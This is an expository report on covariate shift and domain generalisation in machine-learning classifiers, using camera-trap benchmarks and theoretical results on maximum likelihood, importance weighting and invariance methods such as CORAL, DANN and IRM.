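# Domain generalisation as a test of whether classifiers are robust to covariate shift

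## What are covariate shift and domain generalisation?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph to a species. Engineers usually build one by collecting examples that people have already labelled and fitting a model to them, nowadays usually a neural network, until its predictions mostly agree with the labels. Whether the model works on other inputs depends on how they relate to the examples. Engineers usually assume that both come from the same source, but this is often false, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a field biologist moves a camera. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct way of labelling them stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that trains classifiers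 on data from one or more sources and tests them on a source not used in training.

### Kinds of shift

Write X for the input and Y for its label. A data distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of meeting each pair of input and label, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

The factor P(X) describes which inputs occur and how often. The factor P(Y|X) is the label rule, which gives the probability of each label for a given input. For a sharp photograph of a coyote, the rule puts nearly all the probability on "coyote", while for a grey smear at the edge of the frame it may spread the probability over several animals. A classifier's risk is its expected loss over P(X,Y), which equals its error rate if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because only a sample from the distribution is available. Ordinary training, called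 empirical risk minimisation (ERM), therefore pools the available examples and minimises the average loss on them.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways P(X,Y) can change. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a spam filter trained on one person's mail might be installed for a colleague who gets more invoices and fewer newsletters, but a phishing message is spam in either inbox. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, a fever and a dry cough suggested influenza to a doctor in early 2019 but Covid-19 in April 2020. Both shifts can happen at once.

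Label shift is a change in how common the labels are, P(Y), while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays fixed. A classifier of hair colour that moves from Italy to Norway will meet far more blond people, although blond hair looks the same in both countries. It is tempting to treat this as a harmless change in the mix of inputs, but Bayes' rule shows otherwise:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

If P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, the label rule P(Y|X) generally changes too. For example, suppose coyotes produce a certain kind of blurred night photograph twice as often as dogs do. The probability that such a photograph shows a coyote is two thirds where the two animals are equally common, but one third where dogs are four times as common, so the best guess there is "dog". The probability for a sharp photograph of a coyote barely changes, because a dog would almost never produce that image.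 The change in animal numbers therefore alters the rule mainly for ambiguous images, and real datasets contain some of these as well as clear ones. Krueger and colleagues point out that many domain generalisation methods assume a fixed P(Y|X), and that this assumption fails easily, for instance when the label causes the input, as the animal causes the photograph.

All of these are natural shifts, meaning that nobody arranged them with the classifier in mind. A separate literature, on adversarial robustness, studies inputs that somebody has chosen precisely because the classifier gets them wrong, typically by computing a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Krueger and colleagues put both problems in one formula, in which the quantity to keep low is the worst risk over a set F of distributions that the classifier might face:

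R(θ) = max over e in F of Rₑ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Rₑ for its risk on distribution e. The content of F depends on the kind of robustness being studied. With a single training source, researchers on natural shift commonly hold the label rule fixed and let F contain the distributions whose P(X) reweights the training inputs to a limited degree. For adversarial robustness, F contains the distributions that result from moving the inputs a short distance. No classifier can withstand every distribution, so a claim of robustness means little unless F is specified. A classifier that fails on adversarial inputs may still work well on images from a new camera, and vice versa.

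### Training on some domains, testing on another

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as one camera, one hospital or one drawing style. The standard statement of the problem comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which also introduced DomainBed, the software much of the field now uses to compare methods. The learner receives labelled examples from several training domains, each with its own distribution P(Xᵈ,Yᵈ), and must produce one predictor that performs well on a further domain from which it gets no data, labelled or unlabelled. This requires an assumption, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state explicitly, that some statistical regularity holds across the training and test domains. Methods differ in what they assume that regularity to be.

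Domain adaptation is an easier problem that people often confuse with domain generalisation. In domain adaptation, the learner has inputs from the test domain during training, though usually without labels. A biologist who has run a new camera for a month can use domain adaptation, since the photographs show the new background even before anyone has labelled the animals. A company that must ship its classifier before the customer has chosen a site cannot use it, because it has no inputs from that site. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places some methods between the two problems, including test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives once it is in use.

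Domain generalisation dates from 2011, when Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott published a paper on applying what a learner gains from several related classification tasks to a new, unlabelled sample. *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) counts that paper among the field's seminal works, together with Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*. Muandet and colleagues related the problem to transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from earlier tasks on a new one, and described domain generalisation as the case in which the learner has no information about the new task during training. The 2011 paper is slightly more permissive. Its predictor takes an input and a summary of the unlabelled inputs from the same domain, so the paper arguably falls just outside the stricter definition.

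*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same group, illustrates the practical need with flow cytometry. An instrument measures thousands of individual cells from a blood sample, and an expert then sorts them into types. The measurements differ somewhat from person to person, so each person is a domain. The group had expert labels for 30 people, set ten aside for testing and trained on between five and twenty of the others. With the number of training examples fixed, error fell as the number of people rose, which suggests that variety among domains helped independently of the quantity of data. The shift was not purely in the inputs, because the proportions of cell types also differed between people. The group kept only the two types whose proportions were most consistent, but the share of one still ranged from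 about 26% to 38%.

### A camera in a new place

The running example from here on is TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs that Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona released in 2018. The photographs come from camera traps, which biologists fix in one place and which fire automatically when something moves. The data are unusually clean for studying shift because each camera records almost the same background in every frame, and no photographer chooses the moment or the angle. The scenery, vegetation and light differ from one camera to another, but what counts as a coyote stays the same.

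The cameras stood in semi-arid desert and pinyon-juniper woodland in the south-western United States, and their photographs are hard to classify. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same images, lists these problems: poor light, especially at night, motion blur from slow shutters, animals half hidden by plants or cut off by the frame, and animals so close to the lens that their proportions look wrong. DomainBed uses a version with 24,788 images, ten classes and four locations, labelled L100, L38, L43 and L46.

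The usual experiment is the leave-one-domain-out test. The experimenter hides one location, say L100, trains on the photographs from L38, L43 and L46, and measures accuracy on L100. The experimenter then repeats this with each of the other locations hidden in turn and reports the average of the four accuracies. Every choice along the way matters, including the learning rate and when to stop training. In their main comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore held back a fifth of each training location's images and used those to choose the settings, so that the hidden location could not influence them. They repeated the whole procedure three times with new random choices.

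Their network was a ResNet-50, a standard image model, pretrained on a large general collection of photographs. With ordinary training, it classified 50.8% of the images correctly at L100, 42.5% at L38, 57.9% at L43 and 37.6% at L46. The test is still in use, and scores for this kind of network have barely changed. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 52.4%, 47.4%, 55.4% and 40.8% at the same four locations from a new run of ordinary training. The spread between locations matters as much as the average, because a classifier that gets 58% at one unseen place and 38% at another was tested on two rather different shifts, and the average hides that difference.

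### Why the score needs an oracle

A score of 38% at L46 has at least two explanations. The classifier may have failed to carry over what it learned elsewhere, or the photographs at L46 may be so dark and blurred that no classifier could do much better. In the second case, the score would reflect the quality of the camera's images rather than the classifier's ability to generalise. Accuracy on the hidden domain cannot distinguish between these explanations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised this difficulty, asking how anyone could establish an upper bound on what is achievable in an unseen domain.

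A common approach is to train a reference model, called an oracle, on data that includes the test domain, which domain generalisation normally forbids. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) trained an oracle on 80% of the images from all domains, including the test domain, and evaluated it on the remaining 20%. The gap to the oracle is the oracle's accuracy minus that of a model without access to the test domain, and it gives a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost to the shift.

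Results from Teterwak and colleagues show how misleading a raw score can be. They compared a range of methods, all starting from a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. The best method reached 58.5% on TerraIncognita and 63.6% on DomainNet, a collection of 345 kinds of object in six visual styles, from photographs to quick doodles. The oracle reached 92.4% on TerraIncognita but only 70.4% on DomainNet, so the gaps are about 34 points and 7 points. Generalising is therefore much harder on TerraIncognita, although the best scores are similar. DomainNet is mostly hard in itself, while TerraIncognita is hard mainly for a model that has not seen the location.

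An oracle is a reference point that other methods can beat. On OfficeHome, a benchmark of everyday objects in four styles, the best method scored 88.3% and the oracle 86.2%. This can happen because the oracle is one fitted model with its own errors. The gap may also overstate the failure. An oracle can learn from L46's photographs which animals frequent L46, and this helps a lot with ambiguous night images, as the coyote and dog calculation showed. A classifier without data from L46 could not have known this, however well it had learned everything else.

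This report uses "oracle" and "leave-one-domain-out" as defined above, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use them differently. In their "oracle" selection, the experimenter trains only on the permitted domains but chooses the settings by looking at test-domain accuracy, which is a much smaller advantage than training on the test domain. Their "leave-one-domain-out" is a way of choosing settings within the training domains.

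Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested which part of a deep network limits its accuracy on an unseen domain. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numerical features, and the last layer turns those features into a label. They trained the whole network normally on the permitted domains, froze the features, and then retrained only the last layer with test-domain examples added, which a domain generalisation method may not use. Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a network trained throughout with access to the test domain. On these benchmarks, then, ordinary training had mostly extracted the information needed to label the unseen domain, but the last layer did not weight it correctly for that domain.

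### The argument from failure

If the label rule stays the same from one camera to another, a classifier that has learned the rule should work at the new location about as well as the photographs allow. In domain generalisation research, classifiers often do worse than this, so either they did not learn the rule or something other than the distribution of inputs changed.

The inference is valid, and the oracle shows that the photographs in TerraIncognita are, on the whole, good enough to classify. But it does not settle which of the two remaining explanations is right, and both are plausible for camera traps. A network may have learned something other than the rule. Krueger and colleagues use the well-known example of a model that fails to recognise cows on a beach because it relies on the grass that usually surrounds them. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in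 the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A network trained on photographs from fixed cameras could easily make the same mistake, because each camera pairs the same patch of ground with whichever animals live nearby.

The true mapping from image to label may also have changed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz judge that in nearly all of DomainBed's datasets, including TerraIncognita, the domain alters the images but "likely" does not affect this mapping. They did not test this. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report that accuracy sometimes collapses when biologists take a classifier to a new region, partly because the background is new and partly because the region has species that were absent from the training data. A classifier with no label for a species cannot identify it, even if it has learned the old mapping perfectly. Rosenfeld's experiment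 does not settle whether the mapping changed, since retraining the last layer on the test domain could either correct a badly learned mapping or fit a different one.

The argument also depends on what "learned" means. A network can reproduce the label rule on every kind of image that its three training cameras produced and still behave arbitrarily on images unlike any of them. Whether it has learned the rule depends on how much of the input space the rule is supposed to cover, and the theory of covariate shift guarantees robustness only under conditions on that coverage.

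## Why might a good classifier be expected to withstand covariate shift?

The claim that a good classifier should be robust to covariate shift can mean at least three things: that the best possible classifier is robust, that ordinary training will find such a classifier given enough data, or that current classifiers are robust. One can accept the first and doubt the other two. The third has to be tested by experiment. The first two are mathematical, and there is a good case for each, although the case for ordinary training requires conditions that large neural networks may not meet.

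### The best possible classifier

The best label for an input depends only on the label rule at that input. If two thirds of the photographs that look exactly like a particular grey smear show coyotes, "coyote" is the best guess for that smear, however often the camera takes such a photograph. The Bayes classifier, which makes the best guess for every possible input, therefore has the lowest possible risk at every camera that shares the label rule.

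*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof that the same holds for models that output probabilities. Let p(y|x; θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to label y at input x, let θ* be the true parameters, and let the loss be −log p(y|x; θ). At any input x, the expected loss of θ minus that of θ* equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their label probabilities, a measure of difference that is never negative. The average of this difference over inputs is therefore also never negative, whatever the distribution of inputs, so no θ can have a lower expected loss than θ*.

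The Bayes classifier can still be less accurate in some domains than in others. If a new camera takes more blurred photographs, even the Bayes classifier will make more mistakes on that camera's images. It is robust in the sense that no other classifier would do better, so the gap to the oracle is a fairer measure of robustness than the drop in accuracy.

More seriously, a classifier can achieve the lowest possible risk on the training domain without being the Bayes classifier, because that risk does not depend on how it classifies images unlike any from the training cameras. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) allow for this in their definition in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*. They assume that each domain's best predictor agrees with a common predictor on that domain's support, the set of inputs that have some probability of occurring there. The domain does not constrain its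 best predictor outside the support.

### When the model family contains the rule

In practice, an engineer picks a family of models with adjustable parameters and searches only within it for the model that best fits the examples. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This is the same as training with the loss −log p(y|x; θ), the usual loss for neural network classifiers.

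Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, found that whether this method goes wrong under covariate shift depends on whether the family is well-specified, meaning that it contains the true label rule. If it does, ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the true rule as the number of examples grows, and the true rule is best for any distribution of inputs. If it does not, the method converges to the member that best approximates the rule on the training inputs, which may approximate it poorly elsewhere.

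A model that fits its training inputs well can still fail under covariate shift if its family does not contain the true relation. Suppose that the true relation is y = x², without noise, and that the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006. On test inputs uniform between 1 and 2, its error is about 1.34, which is 241 times larger. At x = 2, the line gives 1.83, but the true value is 4. More training examples would not help, since x − 1/6 is already the best line for the training inputs. The best line for the test inputs is 3x − 13/6, which has an error of 1/180 there. The quadratic family a + bx + cx² does contain the true relation, so three examples at different inputs would be enough to determine it everywhere.

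Shimodaira's remedy for a misspecified family is importance weighting. Each training example counts in proportion to the density ratio

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

where p_S is the density of inputs in the source (training) domain and p_T is the density in the target (test) domain. An example of a kind that is three times as common in the target as in the source counts three times. The weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the target risk. For instance, if the target inputs are uniform on the upper half of the training range, from 0.5 to 1, weighting gives the line 1.5x − 13/24. Its error on those inputs is a sixteenth of that of the unweighted line.

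However, importance weighting cannot correct the line tested between 1 and 2, because the training data contain no examples there to weight. The ratio is also usually unknown, and errors in estimating it can badly distort the fit. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses an estimator that is less sensitive to such errors, and proves that its excess error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Both methods need inputs from the target domain, so a learner with a misspecified family cannot use them in domain generalisation.

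### How much data ordinary training needs

Shimodaira's optimality result for ordinary maximum likelihood holds only in the limit of infinite data, and only compared with weighted versions of the same method. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that with a well-specified family and a large enough finite sample, maximum likelihood on source data alone is minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can improve on its worst-case error over the possible true rules by more than a constant factor. Their result is probably the strongest theoretical support for the view that ordinary training should cope with covariate shift.

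Their bound depends on the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. Let ℓ(x, y, β) be the loss for parameters β, and β* the true parameters. The source and target information are

I_S = E_S[∇²ℓ(x, y, β*)] and I_T = E_T[∇²ℓ(x, y, β*)]

Here ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and E_S and E_T are averages over source and target data. If the average source loss curves steeply in some direction, a small error in that combination of parameters noticeably worsens the fit, so the data determine it well. If the loss is nearly flat in that direction, the data say little about it. The inverse I_S⁻¹ therefore describes the uncertainty left in the parameters after training, while I_T describes how much errors in the parameters matter on the target. With d parameters and n source examples, the excess risk on the target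 is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most

c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

where c is a constant and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ge and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. For any algorithm at all, there is a true rule for which the expected excess risk is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n).

For example, let y be a weighted sum of two independent features with mean zero, plus noise of variance 1, and let there be 1,000 training examples. The label rule is the same in the source and the target, but the features have variances 1 and 0.01 in the source and both have variance 1 in the target. For linear regression the information matrix is the matrix of feature variances, so Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) = 1/1 + 1/0.01 = 101. The expected excess squared error is about 101/1,000 = 0.101 on the target and 2/1,000 = 0.002 on the source. (Ge and colleagues define the loss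 as half the squared error, which halves both figures.) The error is fifty times larger on the target even though the model is well-specified and no method could do better than ordinary training. Reducing the target error to 0.002 would take about 50,500 training examples.

The cause is the second feature, which hardly varies in training. The examples therefore give little information about its weight, and an error in that weight has little effect until the feature starts to vary. Reducing its source variance to 0.0001 raises the target error to about 10, and the error grows without bound as the variance approaches zero. At zero, I_S has no inverse, and infinitely many weights fit the training data equally well. More varied training data reduces the problem. If a tenth of the 1,000 examples came from a domain where the second feature had variance 1, its overall variance would be 0.109 and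 the target error would fall to about 0.010. Similarly, training on a greater variety of people helped in the flow cytometry experiments of Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues.

The theorem does not need a bounded density ratio, which is its main advantage over importance weighting. Ge and colleagues work through a linear regression in which all d features have variance 1 and the average input moves a distance a between source and target. The trace is then a² + d. With 100 features and a distance of 10, it rises from 100 to 200, so the excess error only doubles. But the density ratio at the centre of the target distribution is e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, so a weighted fit would depend almost entirely on a few extreme examples. A correct model can therefore generalise to inputs that were extremely rare in training.

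A shift can reduce accuracy even when it has nothing to do with the labels. The paper's example uses logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. The inputs move a distance r perpendicular to the true weights, which leaves the true probability of every label unchanged, but the trace grows from about d to about d + r². The fitted weights are never exactly perpendicular to the shift, because the classifier is fitted without the information that this direction is irrelevant, and the shift magnifies the small error.

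### Do large networks meet the conditions?

The theorem would have little bearing on modern classifiers if they were misspecified. Ge and colleagues argue that this is becoming less of a concern because large models can represent so many functions that almost any true rule is among them, which makes the setting "approximately" well-specified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, reason similarly that adding parameters brings a model closer to the well-specified case and so makes it more robust. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, had already reported a criticism of their own field that importance weighting is unnecessary when the model is complex enough.

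They replied that very complex models have huge variance, meaning that their predictions depend heavily on which examples were in the training set. Somebody therefore has to choose a model of suitable complexity, usually by testing candidates on held-out training data, and under covariate shift that test favours models that suit the training inputs rather than the new ones. For example, suppose the true relation is y = x². Quadratic, cubic and quartic polynomials all include it, so all three families are well-specified. With unit noise and 1,000 examples between 0 and 1, their expected excess squared errors on that range are about 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005. Between 1 and 2, they are about 0.26, 5.9 and 152. Each extra coefficient adds little error on the training range but multiplies the error outside it by more than twenty. A larger family is more likely to contain the true rule, but it also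 has more parameters to estimate from the data.

The theorem also requires that the training loss have a unique minimum, that I_S be invertible and that n exceed a threshold. Neural networks violate the uniqueness condition, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function. That violation is harmless in itself. Ge and colleagues extend their result to phase retrieval, where β and −β always give the same predictions, so it makes no difference which one training finds. Two minima cause trouble if they agree on the training inputs but disagree on the test inputs. The theorem does not cover networks with more parameters than examples, which can easily have many such pairs.

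The sample threshold can also be very large. In the linear example with 100 features, the sufficient number of examples is about 400 with no shift in the average input and about 265,000 with a shift of 10, before constants and logarithmic factors. For logistic regression it grows as d⁴(1 + r⁶), which is at least a trillion for 1,000 features. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may be looser than necessary, because it comes from a general argument rather than one tailored to the model. Training may still succeed with fewer examples than these thresholds, but the guarantee does not cover many practical cases.

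Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, extended the analysis to linear models with more parameters than examples. They assume that the training inputs vary a lot in a few major directions and only slightly in many minor ones. Ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights, then does about as well on the target as on the source, provided that the target inputs do not vary more in the minor directions overall than the source inputs did. If they do, the excess error can fall as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples instead of ten times. Principal component regression, which discards the minor directions before fitting, keeps the faster 1/n rate, but only if the true rule depends mainly on the major directions. Ordinary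 training is therefore no longer always the best choice in this setting, and the better method depends on facts about the true rule that may not be possible to learn from the source data.

Knowing the target inputs can also help. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of Ge and colleagues as one for well-specified, low-dimensional models. For high-dimensional linear regression, the paper proves that the optimal method applies a linear transformation to the best estimate for the source, and that the right transformation depends on how the target inputs vary. It also gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, is already close to optimal. Outside those conditions, a learner that knows nothing about the target is at a disadvantage, however good its model family.

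*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) assumes no parametric family, only that similar inputs have similar outputs, and studies a method that averages the outputs of nearby training examples. The effect of the shift depends on E_T[p_S(x)^(−γ)], an average over target inputs in which p_S is the source density. It is large when many target inputs fall where source examples are scarce. If it is finite for large enough γ, the error falls at the same rate as without any shift, apart from logarithmic factors. If some target inputs fall where the source density is zero, it is infinite for every positive γ and this guarantee no longer holds. The rate without shift is n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of training examples, β is between 0 and 1 and measures how smooth the function is, and d is the number of input dimensions. With β = 1 and two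 input dimensions, halving the error takes four times as many examples. With 100 dimensions it takes about 2⁵¹ times as many, or roughly two million billion, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Image classifiers evidently learn from far fewer examples, so they must be relying on more than pixel-by-pixel similarity, and how they behave on unfamiliar images depends on what else they rely on.

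### Test inputs outside the training data

Overlap is the condition that inputs seen at test time also had some chance of appearing in training. Without it, covariate shift is a weak assumption, because it requires the label rule to be the same in both domains, but the rules can be compared only on inputs that occur in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the related point that source data leave the label rule undefined on inputs outside their support, so concept shift is not well defined there either.

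*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, numbered in order. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. Counting how many points fall in any given interval barely distinguishes the source inputs from the target inputs. Yet a classifier trained on the source will output 0 everywhere and get nearly every target point wrong.

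They turned this into a theorem about all learning algorithms, including those that receive unlabelled inputs from the target. Suppose two label rules agree on every source point and disagree on every target point. The learner receives the same data under either rule, so it produces the same classifier, whose error rates on the target under the two rules add up to 1. For any algorithm and any sample size, at least one of the rules therefore gives an error rate of at least 50% with probability at least one half. Covariate shift holds under both rules and the source and target inputs are arbitrarily close, so these two conditions together cannot guarantee success.

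This is consistent with the theorem of Ge and colleagues, which assumes that the learner has a family of rules containing the true one and that the source data suffice to identify that rule. The impossibility theorem places no restriction on the rule at the target points. A straight line or a quadratic cannot alternate between odd and even points, so a learner who knows that the rule has such a form can exclude the alternation.

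A companion result from Ben-David and colleagues is a bigger problem for the argument that large models are approximately well-specified. Their models are thresholds, which assign label 1 to inputs below some point t and label 0 to inputs above it. The source inputs are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. All the target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source is t = 0.7, which is wrong only on the source inputs above 0.9. If the target labels are 1, ordinary training gets them all wrong, while importance weighting, which concentrates on the source examples above 0.9, gets them all right. If the target labels are 0, the results are reversed. Ben-David and colleagues interleaved the source and target points above 0.9, as in the odd and even example, so both versions are consistent with covariate shift and no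 learner can distinguish them from its data.

In both versions, some threshold classifies the target perfectly and makes few errors on the source, and the construction can make those errors arbitrarily rare. The family is therefore almost well-specified, but a learner may still fail completely, because the target inputs come from the small region where the family does not fit. Approximate well-specification is reassuring only if the approximation is good on the test inputs, which a good fit to the training data does not establish.

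Strict mathematical overlap would not solve the problem either. Ben-David and colleagues note that one could give every missing point some tiny probability in the source without changing the outcome. A kind of photograph with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing will almost certainly be absent from a training set of 25,000. They add that when possible inputs far outnumber examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so almost any labels would be consistent with covariate shift. Ben-David and Urner later proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how the domains are related and with a small family of rules that contains the target rule.

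No two camera-trap photographs are identical pixel by pixel, so overlap between domains is unrealistic for raw images. It is more realistic for the features that a network extracts from them. If the features described the animal and ignored the background, a coyote at a new location would have much the same features as a coyote at an old one. Ruan and colleagues determined exactly what such features would need to guarantee success, assuming unlimited data from the source. The features must keep enough information to predict the label as well as the full image does, and the set of feature values that can occur must be the same in every domain. If the second requirement fails, some classifier that is perfect on the source will do badly on a target. Many invariance methods also try to make each feature value equally common in every domain, which Ruan and colleagues show is unnecessary.

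Such features are hard to find without seeing the target. Ruan and colleagues proved that if features chosen from the source alone beat an uninformative constant on a target outside the source's support, there are many other targets on which they do worse than the constant. But the theorem treats all possible targets alike, and a new camera in the same desert is not an arbitrary target. For classification accuracy, their positive result also assumes that every class occurs in every domain, which is false when a biologist uses a classifier in a region where some of the species are absent.

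More recently, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, trace the problem to how the data are divided into training and test sets. They consider an infinite set of inputs and a known list of possible yes-or-no rules, with no noise. The learner sees the correct answers for a finite number of inputs and must then get every other input right. If the list is finite and the inputs arrive in a fixed order, the learner will succeed after some definite point. But if the list has more than two rules, no training set size is sufficient for every way of dividing the data. With three yes-or-no rules, at least two must agree on any given input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs, and a training set of any size drawn from those inputs cannot separate the pair. As an example of an ordinary failure, they describe a model that adds five-digit numbers perfectly but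 makes mistakes on six-digit ones. A guarantee of domain generalisation therefore applies to a model family under a particular split, and one proved for longer numbers need not hold for new cameras.

These negative results concern the worst case, and many real rules are less awkward. Assumptions about the form of the rule can replace overlap, as the quadratic fitted between 0 and 1 showed. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, proved that this works for a much richer class, the holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values elsewhere. They trained on inputs with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and tested on a larger box. For suitable polynomial and neural network families, the error falls steadily with the number of examples for every test distribution inside the larger box, even one wholly outside the training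 region. The box's maximum size depends on how smooth the function is. In their experiments, networks that learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and the equations of fluid flow also became more accurate on shifted inputs as training data increased, though more slowly than on familiar ones.

Those are regression problems from science and engineering, where theory often gives a reason to expect smoothness. It is much less clear what would justify that expectation for photographs of animals. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) offers one candidate. It treats each input as generated from two parts, one that determines the label, such as the species, and one that varies between domains, such as the light. A learner can still recover the label from an unfamiliar input if the varying part is close enough to its training values. The permitted distance is half the smallest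 gap between images of different classes, divided by a bound on how quickly an image changes as the varying part does. The permitted change in light or background would therefore be small for coyotes and domestic dogs, which look alike, and could be larger for a bird.

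## How do domain generalisation methods try to make classifiers robust?

Ordinary training ignores which domain each example came from, and most domain generalisation methods use that information. If the training photographs come from three cameras, a pattern that holds at all three is more likely to hold at a fourth than a pattern found at only one. The methods differ in the pattern they look for, and so in the kind of shift they could correct. Most of them minimise a sum of the form

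average training loss + λ × penalty

where the penalty measures how badly the pattern fails across the training domains and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0, such a method is just ordinary training.

### Matching feature distributions

The oldest approach tries to remove the differences between cameras from the input to the network's last layer. Let Φ(x) be the features that the earlier layers extract from an image x. If these features have the same distribution at every training camera, they don't indicate which camera took the image, and we can hope that they will have the same distribution at a new camera too.

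CORAL, which Baochen Sun and Kate Saenko introduced for domain adaptation in 2016, compares simple statistics. For each pair of training domains i and j, the version in DomainBed computes the average feature vectors μ and the covariance matrices C, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Up to constant factors, the penalty is

‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²

DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network of Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues (2016), can detect subtler differences because it uses a second classifier, which learns to predict from Φ(x) which camera took the photograph. Meanwhile, the feature layers minimise the label loss minus λ times this domain classifier's loss, so they learn to make the animals easy to classify and the camera hard to predict.

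Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* that most such methods assume that the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), changes while the class proportions, P(Y), stay fixed. Krueger and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that matching features is a mistake if the proportions change. Suppose coyotes make up 60% of the animals at one camera and 20% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both cameras, the classifier will label the same share of animals as coyotes at both. Its error rate at each camera is at least the gap between that share and the true share of coyotes, and the two gaps add up to at least 40 percentage points. The average error rate is therefore at least 20%, even if every photograph is perfectly clear. This also matters for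 covariate shift, because a change in P(X) usually changes P(Y) even when the label rule stays fixed.

Yeom and colleagues separate the two problems in a bound on the risk in a new domain:

new risk ≤ training risk + Σ |π(c) − π₀(c)| R(c) + L Σ π(c) W(c)

Both sums run over the classes c. Class c makes up a share π(c) of the new domain and π₀(c) of the training data, R(c) is the training loss on that class, and W(c) is the distance between its features in the new domain and in training. The constant L limits how fast the loss can change with the features. Feature matching tries to reduce the last term but does not address the middle one. Nobody can compute W(c) for an unseen domain, so Yeom and colleagues bound it using a training loss that pulls each class together across domains. But their bound also adds the diameter of the whole feature space, which W(c) can never exceed. The bound therefore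 does not guarantee that reducing that loss brings an unseen domain closer.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a different pattern. Under invariant risk minimisation (IRM), features may be common in one domain and rare in another, but their relation to the label must be the same everywhere. In practice this means finding features Φ for which one last layer w is the best possible in every training domain at once:

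minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every training domain e

Their main example has two inputs, one a cause of the output and the other an effect of it. Each domain has its own noise level v:

X₁ = noise of variance v
Y = X₁ + noise of variance v
X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The training domains have v = 10 and v = 20. Pooling them equally gives the rule Y = 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂, with mean squared errors of about 0.92 and 0.96. The rule Y = X₁ has much larger training errors, 10 and 20, but its weight is right in every domain, whereas the best weights for X₁ and X₂ together depend on v. If X₂ is held at 100 in a new domain with v = 10, the pooled rule's error rises to about 8,800, while the error of Y = X₁ is still 10.

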